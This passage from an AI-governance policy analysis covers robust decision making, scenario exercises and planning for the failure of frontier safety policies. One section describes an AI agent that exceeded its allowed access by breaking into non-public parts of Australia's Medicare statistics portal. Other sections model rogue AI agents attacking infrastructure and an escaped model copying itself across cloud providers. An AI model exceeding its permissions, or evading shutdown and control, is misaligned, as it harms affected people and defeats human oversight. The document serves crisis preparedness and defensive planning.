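An analyst who weakened one step at a time would find that growth always stops, and would miss the threshold. The team suggests finding steps that amplify the signal. For example, the public might react to what an incident implies about the future, or politicians might do more than voters demand. A step that increased the signal by 20 percent would bring *k* back up to 0.56 in the last row, and growth would stop at about 8 gaps. The team also thinks modest transparency laws could be more valuable than they appear if they shorten the delay after an incident.

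The equations leave a lot out. For example, rules may come into force all at once, a breakthrough could suddenly raise *a*, and the limiter could weaken if companies capture the regulator. The equations are best used to check whether a plan has any process that could outpace capability growth, not to estimate when that would happen.

### Reddel's design for a full analysis

Max Reddel proposed a more ambitious, three-stage approach in *Rebooting AI Governance* (2023). Analysts build a model, search it for good policies, then test those policies in a very large number of futures.

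Reddel recommends an agent-based model, in which each simulated actor follows its own rules and their interactions produce the overall result. In a model of catastrophic risk, the agents could include AI developers, regulators, international bodies, the public and the AI systems themselves. The uncertainties might include the speed of capability growth, the number of secret laboratories and the public's willingness to push back. Governments could monitor the chip supply chain, require audits or license developers. Analysts would judge the results by measures such as safety, the cost of compliance and how fairly the benefits are shared.

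Reddel suggests using evolutionary algorithms for the search. Such an algorithm starts with a varied set of policies, keeps those that offer the best trade-offs, combines and alters them to make new ones, and repeats. It ends with a set of Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that no available policy does better than any of them on one measure without doing worse on another. People then choose among these policies according to their values.

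The search would cover only the futures in which the system does badly, and the final test would cover tens of thousands. Searching in fewer futures saves a lot of computing. If the program tries 100 policies in each of 200 rounds, searching in five bad futures takes 100,000 runs, while searching in 10,000 futures would take 200 million. The final test matters because a policy designed for five bad futures may be needlessly expensive in the others.

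The choice of an agent-based model is more debatable. Reddel argues that standard economic models assume foresight and stable markets, which could be misleading if AI advances quickly and people panic. This is fair, but an agent-based model needs rules of behaviour for each type of agent, and there is little evidence on how a government would behave in such a crisis. RAND's hundred-year study used a much simpler model that could still represent a collapse. A team starting now would probably learn more from several small models that give different results than from one large model that nobody can check.

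Reddel's design would also need to be extended to test partly achieved plans. An optimizer normally assumes that a government carries out its chosen policy. Analysts could instead treat the success of each measure as uncertain, as RAND did with the Californian agency's recycling goal. For instance, chip monitoring might cover anywhere from 40 to 100 percent of advanced chips, and licensing might start up to three years late. The optimizer would then favour policies that still work when some of their measures fail.

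The post is a rough sketch, as Reddel acknowledges, and contains no working model or results.

### Has nobody done this?

Three years later, Dawn Drescher again called for someone to build such a model in *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* (2026). The builder could publish it as free software, set up a consultancy to adapt it for each think tank, or, as a fallback, start a new think tank. Drescher proposes combining robust decision making with dynamic adaptive planning, in which an organization starts with a plan that looks good enough, chooses signposts for situations in which the plan would fail, and prepares its responses while the plan is under way.

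The proposal separates broad strategy from operational and tactical questions. One strategic question is whether releasing a model's weights makes misuse more likely. A tactical one is which officials a think tank should contact in the two days after China begins a siege of Taiwan, and which of its prepared policies to offer them. Drescher argues that events can combine in too many ways for people to write out as scenarios. The essay's example includes three ways for China to attack or blockade Taiwan, four possible outcomes for the chip factories, three American preparations that either happened or did not, and a Dutch government that will or won't restrict exports of chipmaking machines. These factors alone give 3 × 4 × 2³ × 2 = 192 futures.

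Wilmes and Sytsma have both done this kind of computational exploratory modelling for AI governance, though Drescher knew of nobody doing it. By 2023, Wilmes had run an arms race model in thousands of futures and searched the results with PRIM, and Sytsma's 2025 study of automation policies used robust decision making. The published work is much more consistent with the narrower claim that nobody models tactical decisions this way, since neither study would help a think tank decide, for example, whom to phone.

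Another project in the same round of AI Safety Camp planned to simulate a market in permits for large training runs when monitoring is unreliable and enforcement is limited. The team would compare ways of allocating the permits and of auditing the laboratories that hold them. This comes closer than the pause model to testing a partly achieved plan, because the simulation would include imperfect enforcement from the start.

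Drescher is more worried about whether anyone would use the model. Think tanks may have no time for a new method, and a consultancy might struggle even to get a meeting, so Drescher advises checking demand before building anything. Participants in the California workshops found scenario discovery hard to explain, which supports this caution.

Another concern is that think tanks adapting the same base model may all overlook the same danger. Suppose each of five think tanks has a 20 percent chance of missing a particular threat. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. If they all rely on one model that has a 20 percent chance of omitting the threat, the chance that all five miss it is 20 percent. Drescher thinks the benefits outweigh this risk and that think tanks could coordinate to reduce it. Coordination would help only if it led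 some of them to use different models. If they only compare results from the same model, they will agree and may take that as confirmation.

The essay also acknowledges that subtle programming flaws could lead to bad advice, but describes serious harm as far-fetched because policy experts would notice a suspicious recommendation. That seems too optimistic, because experts will probably catch an absurd result but may accept a wrong one that matches what they already believe.

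Signposts can also fail. Drescher notes that when governments and companies keep their plans secret, a warning may not come until it is time to act. A think tank would then have to prepare for many events that will never happen, and small organizations rarely have the resources to do that.

### Probabilities instead of futures

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) also set out to map the disputes about advanced AI, but its long-term plan, quoted in a reader's comment on *Rebooting AI Governance*, was to turn a map of hypotheses into a model that calculates probabilities. Experts would estimate the uncertain quantities, and the program would repeatedly draw random values from those estimates, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. It might then calculate the probability that transformative AI arrives by a certain date, or that a particular approach prevents a catastrophe.

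The difference from robust decision making is clearest when several assumptions must all hold. Suppose a plan needs three, and experts give each an 80 percent chance. If the assumptions are independent, the plan has a 51 percent chance of success. If they can only fail together, from one underlying cause, the chance is 80 percent, and if no two can fail together, it is 40 percent. The experts' estimates are consistent with all three results. A modeller can add the common causes to the map or report the whole range, but a single figure hides how much the result depends on how the failures are related. An RDM analyst would look for the damaging combinations first and leave the probabilities until the end.

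The two approaches can still work together. MTAIR's plan allowed users to replace the experts' estimates with their own and see how the case for a strategy changes, which is close to exploratory modelling. Averaging expert opinions is riskier because it can hide disagreement. If half the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent and half at 90 percent, the average is 50 percent, which none of them believes.

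### Can language models do the work?

Language models could make all these projects cheaper. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking ChatGPT 5.2 Instant to turn a description of a problem into a working simulation. The procedure has four steps: list the parts of the model, add the viewpoints of different stakeholders, combine them into one model, and write the code. The resulting program can run directly in the EMA Workbench, the free exploratory modelling software that Drescher recommends.

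They used a version of the lake problem and an electricity market in which a wind-power company must bid before it knows how strong the wind will be. For the market, they tried both a full description and a short one that left out many details. The table shows the average number of corrections the language model needed over four attempts.

| Step | Lake | Market, full description | Market, short description |
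|---|---|---|---|
| List the parts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Add viewpoints | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Combine them | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Write the code | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Total | 3.6 | 2.8 | 6.1 |

Three to six corrections is not many for a working model, but Pei and colleagues did not count the hours spent or compare the procedure with modelling by hand. They also knew the right answer in advance. In one attempt at the lake problem, the program calculated the pollution threshold incorrectly, and the researchers found the error through testing. Such an error could reverse the advice to the villagers, and someone without a reference version might never notice it.

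Newer language models write much better code, so programming errors are probably less of an obstacle by December 2026. Missing details are a harder problem. The short market description needed the most corrections because the researchers had to supply facts that it left out, and every description of AI policy leaves out facts that nobody has. No standard pause treaty exists to check the program against. The language model can suggest how companies might respond to a treaty, but people still have to decide whether to believe its suggestions.

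Researchers can also use language models to evaluate the policies themselves. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) looked for policy packages that would reduce harms from AI in the media. Members of the public had suggested 31 measures against political manipulation, giving 2³¹ (about 2.1 billion) possible packages, which the researchers searched with an evolutionary algorithm. For each package tested, a language model rewrote three short stories about the harm as if the measures were in force, then rated how severe and widespread the harm still was. The package's score combined the reduction in harm with the measures' cost and popularity.

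The weights on these three aims greatly changed the results. When all three counted equally, the best package usually had one or two measures and lowered severity by 1.28 points on a five-point scale, averaged over three kinds of harm. When only harm counted, the best package averaged 11 measures and lowered severity by 1.76 points, but often included measures that experts considered illegal or technically impossible. The smaller package thus achieved nearly three quarters of the larger one's reduction in severity.

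The study did not test whether a package would still be useful if most of it failed, though that result might suggest it would. Barnett and colleagues varied what people value, which is one part of deep uncertainty, but the stories were written as if the measures were in force. They also measured perceived rather than actual harm. The language model's severity ratings correlated well with people's (0.79), but a story in which a new law works may be convincing even if the law would fail. The same method could test partial success if the language model also rewrote each story with some measures missing, late or unenforced.

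Language models therefore reduce the work of writing and running a model more than the work of deciding what belongs in it. Drescher likewise expects consultancies to spend a larger share of their time meeting clients as software gets cheaper. The pause model would be a good place to start. A language model could help translate it into Python and run it in thousands of futures, which would remove the software limits that led the team to postpone its sensitivity analysis. Campaigners, companies and officials would still have to agree on how strongly public anger affects regulation, or at least on a range wide enough to include all their views.

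## AGI strategies tested by scenarios and exercises

Strategists tend to test plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by comparing a few imagined futures, or by putting officials through an imagined crisis, and looking for steps that would help in most cases. AGI usually means AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person, though researchers dispute the definition. Most AGI strategies have never been run through a computer simulation. Scenarios and exercises are quicker than modelling and can reveal assumptions that a modeller would not have thought to include. They are less useful for estimating how much of a strategy's benefit would remain if several assumptions failed together.

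### Six strategies for the United States

The Trump administration issued an AI Action Plan in July 2025, but RAND researchers Mazarr and Agachi (2025) argued in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* that few people were working on a national strategy for the wider changes AI could bring. They surveyed existing strategies, identified the main difficulties and described six archetypes, each with a different national goal. The table is based on a summary written by ChatGPT and published by Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, *RAND's Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, so its wording may differ from RAND's.

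| Strategy | Theory of success | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible technology leadership | The US keeps its lead in models, chips and computing power | Reliance on private capital, China's state-led effort, open models that erode the lead |
| Domestic diffusion | Using AI throughout the economy matters more than inventing it | Job disruption, hesitant agencies, safety failures |
| Global network predominance | Other countries depend on American chips, cloud services and data centres | Foreign backlash, subsidized Chinese alternatives, high costs |
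| Domestic safety and alignment | People adopt AI they can trust, which strengthens US leadership | Slower innovation, foreign developers who ignore US rules, no good measure of alignment |
| Shared benefits for Americans | Better jobs, health care and education keep the public on side | Inequality and distrust |
| Shared benefits for the world | Helping other countries wins support and reduces instability | Better Chinese offers to poorer countries, tight US budgets |

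Each entry in the last column describes how a load-bearing assumption could fail. The comparison is qualitative and concludes that no single strategy is enough. Combining strategies helps only if they don't all fail for the same reason. According to the summary, losing technological leadership would weaken all the other strategies. That seems too strong for domestic diffusion, because cheap open models could erode the American lead while making AI easier for American firms to adopt.

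*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026) identifies a related conflict. People who prioritize frontier innovation assume that breakthroughs will be hard to copy, while those who want to spread American systems abroad often assume they will be easy to copy. A government that pursues both goals hedges against being wrong about copying, but it will probably waste some money either way.

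Mazarr and Agachi end with several "no-regret" steps as initial foundations for a comprehensive strategy, which should be worthwhile whichever strategy the government later chooses. However, few steps have zero regret in the strict sense. Suppose backup systems for the power grid cost 2 and would prevent 40 in damage from a major cyberattack. Building them has a regret of 2 if no attack comes, and not building them has a regret of 38 if one does. They are worth the money if the chance of an attack is above 5 percent, but a government with a fixed budget still has to compare them with other worthwhile projects.

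Even steps that suit all six strategies may depend on a capable government. The summary lists bureaucratic inertia, slow decisions and a lack of expertise among the government's constraints. If a step needs a capable agency and the government can't staff one, the step will fail under every strategy.

### Riding out the race

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that countries may race recklessly because they expect whoever reaches AGI first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the American AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, drawing on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The strategy is meant to prevent a disaster on the way to AGI and leave decision makers with as many options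 as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

AGI Rideout could remain useful despite several kinds of mistake about the race. If a rival reached AGI first, the United States would lose its lead but might still be able to defend itself. If AGI arrived late or never, stronger defences would still help against ordinary sabotage and cyberattacks. The strategy would also lose little if victory were worth less than people expect. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* raises this possibility, arguing that winning the race guarantees no economic, social or military benefit.

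The strategy depends much more on defenders keeping up. If a countermeasure takes 12 months to develop and the adversary's capabilities double in that time, the countermeasure will face a threat twice as strong as the one it was designed for. If those capabilities double every three months, the threat will be 16 times as strong. Deterrence also offers little protection if Americans lose control of their own AI system, because the system may not fear retaliation, but resilience would still limit the damage.

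Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes a similar strategy of mutual restraint, better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, resilience. It is an alternative to a plan in which great powers would threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. The strategy explicitly rests on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that no country gets a single chance to dominate the others. A sharp threshold could give one country that chance, though Mazarr thinks resilience would absorb some of the shock. The loss would be gradual if a rival moved ahead slowly, but it might become a threshold loss if the rival made a sudden leap. Nobody has estimated how large a leap the strategy could withstand.

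In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) proposes that catastrophic and irreversible risks should limit which strategies are permissible, and that countries should make other trade-offs only within that limit. This principle could justify giving priority to avoiding disaster. It is easy to apply if some strategies carry no such risk. But if both racing and falling behind could lead to catastrophe, the planner has to decide how much risk is tolerable, which is hard without some idea of the probabilities.

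### Keeping options open

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well later. They state their four assumptions openly:

- AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
- Its capabilities, risks and benefits are deeply uncertain.
- A technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight.
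- Building the necessary institutions will take years.

They recommend reporting and transparency rules, audits, whistleblower protections, government testing of models, better security at AI companies and hiring many more experts. They expect these measures to place little burden on companies. For example, they estimate that an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

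Winter and Bullock also want rules that officials can update when an assumption fails. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. That cutoff would soon have been out of date. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, and the final training run of its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the cutoff would have required a new law, whereas an agency could have revised its own definition much faster.

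The strategy can still help if planners are wrong about which risks will appear, because the same staff and information could help with many of them. But if AI progress stalls, most of the preparation will be redundant. Winter and Bullock accept this and would fund a measure even if there were a 95 percent chance of wasting the money. They also report that the American and European governments are struggling to hire qualified people. Redundant preparation would therefore also take scarce experts away from useful projects.

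Transformative AI is more dangerous if it arrives early. Suppose the institutions take four years to build and transformative AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten. A government that starts now has a 60 percent chance of being ready, and one that waits two years has a 40 percent chance. This supports starting early, but even a government that starts now has a 40 percent chance of being only partly prepared. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that preparation may not be enough if severe risks are imminent.

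A government can also lose options while it prepares. For instance, once a company has published a model's weights, no regulator can recall every copy. Winter and Bullock oppose a treaty banning frontier AI development and think it has no realistic chance in the near future, so they would not give much weight to losing the chance for one. A planner who thinks such a treaty might later be necessary should take that loss into account. Even the best-informed government may do nothing, or learn of the danger too late.

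The opposite concern is that governments will use their new capacity too readily, or abuse it. Winter and Bullock rely on elected bodies to supervise the regulators, and they leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals because of the risk of abuse. They argue that better safety testing would help a government protect its citizens without making it equally able to threaten them. This argument is convincing for testing and whistleblower protection but less so for hiring, because an abusive government could give its new experts other work.

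### Five scenarios with ten endings

None of these strategies comes with a common set of futures in which to test it. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), published by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios that could be used this way. To write them, the team consulted experts, identified the main uncertain factors, and used morphological analysis, in which analysts list the possible values of each factor and look for combinations that fit together.

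The result depends mainly on whether AI-automated research drives rapid progress towards fully autonomous, general-purpose agents or gives way to a plateau, and on whether development is concentrated under one dominant actor or spread among several. The scenarios range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, and each has two endings. In Big AI, for instance, a few companies come to control very capable agents. In one ending, the economy runs on tireless digital workers and leaves labour and ethics behind. In the other, the companies become too powerful for governments to challenge.

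The paired endings in Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* are useful for testing a plan because they begin from the same situation. In the Plateau scenario, progress slows as developers run short of good data and investors lose interest. In 2027 a leading company tries one last training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used. If it fails, AI stocks crash but useful, affordable AI continues to spread. If it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model with open weights, and within months hackers are using versions without safeguards. Whether a policy that encouraged open models would look wise or reckless therefore depends on the result of the training run.

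The researchers list each scenario's assumptions, so readers can check them against events. In the Plateau scenario, AI agents in 2026 still struggle with long tasks, and large organizations can handle cybercrime even in the version where the final run fails. But by April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, many of them critical, which fits the early part of Plateau badly. A planner could drop that scenario or move its slowdown to a later date.

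*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) uses four scenarios to choose a strategy for countries other than the United States and China. The scenarios differ in how fast frontier AI improves and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap alternatives. In June 2026 the US government briefly cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, so access to American AI is clearly a vulnerable assumption for US allies. The authors recommend controlling something the AI supply chain cannot do without. They think this leverage would be valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. It would be worth much less if the United States found another supplier, which could happen in any of the four scenarios.

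*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares three strategies across different timelines and levels of alignment difficulty. It favours cooperative development, for example, if alignment is easy and there is plenty of time. This kind of comparison shows which strategy to choose if the planner knows the future, but not which is most robust, since a strategy that comes second in every future may be safer than one that comes first in some and fails disastrously in others.

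### A robot insurgency, played four times

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises test how people would respond to a crisis. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) expect US AGI policy to develop mainly through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for governments to settle everything in advance. They ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times, beginning in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each two-hour session simulated a meeting of senior national security officials who had to advise the president.

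In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories, and their goals are unknown.

The participants' choices depended mainly on whom they blamed. They considered a Chinese attack an act of war that would require a forceful response, including steps to stop China from acting against Taiwan. For a terrorist attack, they wanted China in an international coalition, and for an attack by a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They could not prepare to confront China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

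Some invented numbers show why they gave such importance to identifying the attacker.

| Response | Result if China did it | Result if AI agents did it | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilize against China | 60 | 0 | 70 |
| Cooperate with China | 10 | 70 | 50 |
| Strengthen defences and wait | 40 | 40 | 30 |

Waiting has the smallest maximum regret, but it has the best average result only if the chance that China is responsible is between 50 and 67 percent. If the two causes are equally likely, waiting yields 40 on average, and knowing the cause before choosing would raise the average to 65.

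Participants also looked for "no-regret" responses that would make sense whoever was responsible for the attack. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating a data centre could still disrupt hospitals or banks that relied on it. In all four sessions, participants doubted that the government could shut down vulnerable systems on a large scale, and they did not know which ones to shut down first.

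Other gaps appeared once participants knew they were facing a rogue AI. They wanted ways to analyse it quickly, strike back at it and restore infrastructure from backups. They also wanted a back channel to China to be already in place. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In the two sessions that discussed messages to the public, participants disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves.

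Only one of the four groups pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telecommunications network. This may be the most important gap for a partly achieved plan, because the officials would need that network to coordinate shutdowns, contact China and inform the public. A response plan with a separate section for each task could seem thorough but fail at all three if the network were compromised.

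If each session has a one-in-four chance of raising such a problem, four sessions have a 68 percent chance of finding it, and ten have a 94 percent chance. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger series of ten exercises, in which 119 participants considered a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. They gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. So participants in both scenarios wanted to find out quickly what they were facing. Such findings are useful for capability-based planning, in which governments build capacities that would help against many different threats.

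### A few scenarios or thousands of runs?

The four runs of Robot Insurgency involved different people but broadly the same attack, and AI agents were always responsible, so the runs were not four futures in the modellers' sense. The exercises therefore reveal a good deal about how officials might argue, hesitate and improvise, but not whether the chosen responses would have worked or how often such a crisis would occur.

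People can also contribute facts and options missing from the scenario. Participants noticed the communications problem because they tried to imagine following their own advice. A computer model would reveal it only if somebody had already included the network and its links to each response. Games are also relatively cheap, and busy officials can take part without preparation. Similarly, a minister can read a written scenario about open models and understand why a policy might fail without learning to interpret a statistical search.

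Computer models are better than written scenarios at finding failures that depend on particular combinations or amounts. For example, a strategy with ten assumptions, each of which can hold or fail, has 1,024 possible futures. If the strategy collapses in 5 percent of them, ten futures chosen at random would have only a 40 percent chance of including a collapse. Skilled scenario writers look for trouble, so they should do better than chance. But in RAND's hundred-year study, a weak environmental policy passed in three well-known scenarios and failed under slightly different assumptions.

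Thousands of runs can also show how quickly a benefit disappears. A scenario in which defenders fall behind can show officials that AGI Rideout could fail, but not whether it would fail after a delay of three months or three years. Analysts could estimate this by varying the delay and the speed of the adversary's progress. The estimate would be only as reliable as their assumptions about how attacks and defences interact, and there is little evidence on that for AGI.

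Governments could alternate between exercises and models. Smith and colleagues plan to repeat Robot Insurgency with changes such as letting participants identify the attacker quickly, which would help show how much that ability helps. Analysts could also put the responses and weak points from the exercises into a simple model and use scenario discovery to describe the futures in which the responses fail. Officials could then play through one of those futures, starting with the telephone network already down.

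## Preparing for the failure of frontier safety policies

The leading AI companies publish frontier safety policies, which name dangerous capability levels, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model needs once it reaches one. Anthropic calls its levels AI Safety Levels, OpenAI uses the ratings High and Critical, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. If the safeguards fail, the policy is only partly achieved, and the damage depends on how well companies and governments respond.

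In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that these policies assume prevention will work. They commit a company to add safeguards or hold back a model, but they don't set out how cloud providers, regulators and rival companies should act together if a dangerous model gets loose. They also treat each hazard separately, so no trigger covers a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems.

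"Assume" is a little strong, because the companies do monitor their models after release, as Mengesha acknowledges. The narrower claim that nobody has agreed on a shared response is easier to defend. The lack of one matters even if prevention is very reliable. If ten companies each have an independent 1 percent chance of a serious failure every year, the chance of at least one failure in five years is about 40 percent.

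### Why companies underinvest

Mengesha attributes this to the fact that a company pays for its own preparations while everyone shares the benefit. Suppose a response team costs $10 million a year and prevents $50 million in expected damage, of which only $4 million would have fallen on the company. The company would lose money by funding the team, even though society as a whole would come out ahead.

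Companies also have reasons to keep their plans vague, since this leaves them room to bargain with regulators and competitors, while a precise trigger limits what managers can do later. A trigger that goes off too easily damages a company's credibility, and one that goes off too late lets harm build up. Someone also has to keep paying for the monitoring, or it declines into occasional check-ins.

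Mengesha adds evidence from experiments on climate cooperation. When players did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay, they stopped investing enough to avoid it, even though they preferred to cooperate. This supports a shared response plan only indirectly, because companies would learn how others intend to react but still not know where the threshold was.

### A registry of if-then plans

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a library of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans in a standard format, stating what triggers action, what they will do and what resources they have set aside. The authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and overlaps, and update the library after drills and real incidents.

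One scenario that Mengesha says current policies don't cover is a model that escapes but fails to improve itself. Suppose the panel describes an unreleased model that has copied itself onto rented computers at a cloud provider. It can make more copies there, but it has not harmed anyone yet. Four organizations file these hypothetical plans:

| Organization | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | It confirms that its model is running outside its network | Tell the national cyber agency within 72 hours |
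| Cyber agency | A company reports an escaped model and there is evidence of serious harm | Order cloud providers to suspend the accounts within 24 hours |
| Cloud provider | The agency gives an order | Suspend the accounts within 2 hours and keep the evidence |
| Grid operator | The agency issues a warning | Run the grid by manual control for up to 48 hours |

Each plan looks sensible by itself, but together they would leave the model running, because the cloud provider is waiting for the agency to act and the agency is waiting until harm occurs. The authority could spot this by reading the plans side by side and ask the agency to act on any confirmed escape.

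It could then add up the delays for the three steps, which total up to 72 + 24 + 2 = 98 hours after the company confirms the escape. If there is one copy when the company confirms the escape and the number doubles every day, there will be about 17 by the time the provider acts. If the company instead reported within 4 hours, the total would be 30 hours and there would be two or three copies. Fast reporting would therefore limit the spread even if nothing else improved. Ending the incident is harder, because a single copy at a provider outside the registry could start the process again.

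Mengesha draws on fields that already have shared procedures. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and a common scale for nuclear accidents lets governments describe severity without arguing over terms. Those arrangements took decades to build, and Mengesha concedes that AI incidents are harder to classify and may leave less time to learn from mistakes.

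### From scenarios to capabilities

A registry records what organizations intend to do, but governments also need to know what they themselves should be able to do. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with capability-based planning, which defence and homeland security planners already use. Britain shows the danger of preparing for the most likely crisis instead. Pandemic influenza topped its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not account for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as COVID-19.

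The method has four steps:

1. **Choose varied scenarios.** The team used four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. Each class has three two-way distinctions, which give 2³ = 8 combinations. For cyber threats, the distinctions are whether somebody intends the harm, whether few or many actors have the capability, and whether a human approves the decisive action.
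2. **List the capabilities.** Each one pairs a function with a target. "Contain" and "deployment", for example, make up the ability to cut off a model that is already in use. The team listed 65 capabilities.
3. **Rate each capability in each scenario.** Raters first ask whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
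4. **Apply a decision rule.** The same ratings can serve a government that wants broadly useful capabilities or one that cares most about the worst cases.

The team proposes prioritizing a capability if it is valuable across many futures or offers cheap protection against the most severe ones. They measure broad value by counting the scenarios in which the capability is at least partly effective and has no severe side effects, and protection by counting the severe scenarios in which it is at least partly effective and has no substitute.

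In a pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most decision rules. The order changed when a capability counted only if it could alter the course of a crisis. Mobilizing institutions met this test in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing deployed models met it in 32 percent, the highest share. Mengesha and colleagues put little weight on this ranking, which is wise with so few ratings.

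The formula used to test for cheap protection leaves out cost, so it would give the same score to a telephone list and a billion-dollar shutdown system if both were effective and irreplaceable. A government would have to add costs before using the scores to set a budget.

The pilot's most worrying result was that, in some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities had no substitute. The team concluded that a gap in any one of them would defeat the whole response. If each of the 12 had an independent 95 percent chance of working, all of them would work only 54 percent of the time. But the yes-or-no rating may exaggerate the harm from a partial gap. For instance, containing 80 percent of the AI's copies might still give responders more time. The raters also judged each capability as if those it relied on were missing and those that followed it were in place, so their scores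 can't show which combinations of gaps a government could survive.

### The missing RDM analysis

Both papers refer to robust decision making (RDM), but neither runs an RDM analysis. Mengesha recommends it as an alternative to planning from forecasts. Mengesha and colleagues apply some of its principles, such as considering a broad set of futures and not relying on probabilities early on, but they use people's ratings instead of a model. They also don't revise and retest a strategy after finding where it fails.

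An RDM analysis of the escaped model could start from a simple equation:

copies at shutdown = 2^(total delay ÷ doubling time)

| Part of the analysis | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Model | The equation above, with separate delays for detection, reporting, the government's order and the shutdown |
| Futures | Several thousand combinations of doubling time, delays, the share of cloud providers taking part and the chance that safeguards fail |
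| Strategies | No shared plan, filed plans, filed plans with drills and staff on call, or the same money spent on prevention |
| Failure | More than 100 copies at any time, or any copy still running after 14 days |

The faster plan has a total delay of 30 hours. If copies double daily, there are 19 at shutdown when either the company reports three days late or the agency is three days late. When both are three days late, there are 152, and the response fails. A drill that tested one late organization at a time would miss this failure.

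Nobody knows how fast an escaped model would copy itself, so the analysis could not predict the outcome of a real escape. Analysts could use scenario discovery to test whether failures mostly involve late reports, slow governments or missing providers, and then compare the regret of each strategy. This would give a government a better basis than a count of ratings for deciding which remedy to fund first.

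### Secrecy, empty promises and weaker prevention

Companies and governments will not want to reveal their weaknesses. Mengesha proposes publishing the scenarios but restricting access to the plans, and beginning with national registries or agreements between allies. That seems workable, but without access to the plans, outsiders could not check whether a company's promises were realistic.

A company might also file a plan that looks good but that it can't or won't carry out. Mengesha suggests making companies post a bond, which they would lose if they did not act when their trigger was met. If acting costs $50 million and the authority can prove a breach only half the time, the bond has to exceed $100 million for acting to be less expensive on average. A bond also gives companies a reason to choose triggers that are hard to meet, so the authority would have to review the triggers too. Regular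 drills may be a better test of whether a company can carry out its plan, since it can't pass one with paperwork alone.

Planning for failure could weaken prevention if companies take more risks because they have a response ready. Mengesha still considers prevention the better investment against existential risk, and asks only where additional effort would do the most good. Suppose a shared plan cuts the harm from a failure by 30 percent, and the chance of failure is 1 percent. The benefit disappears if the plan makes companies careless enough to raise that chance above about 1.4 percent. If the harm is irreversible and the plan can't reduce it, any extra carelessness increases the expected harm.

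Mengesha proposes that companies with good response plans might receive "regulatory forbearance", meaning lighter treatment by regulators. This reward could weaken prevention if a regulator relaxed its safety requirements in return for a written plan. Eligibility for government contracts, which Mengesha also suggests, would be a safer reward if the safety requirements stayed the same.

### The Medicare breach

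In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent's task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions, and it gained access to non-public parts of the system when it had trouble finding the figures, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records.

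Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Period | Days | Could a filed plan have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach on 19 June until OpenAI had recorded it, by 12 August | Up to 54 | Only by requiring better monitoring |
| Until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September | About 29 | Yes, with a reporting deadline |
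| Until the agency's staff saw the email on 11 September | 1 | Yes, with a contact on duty |
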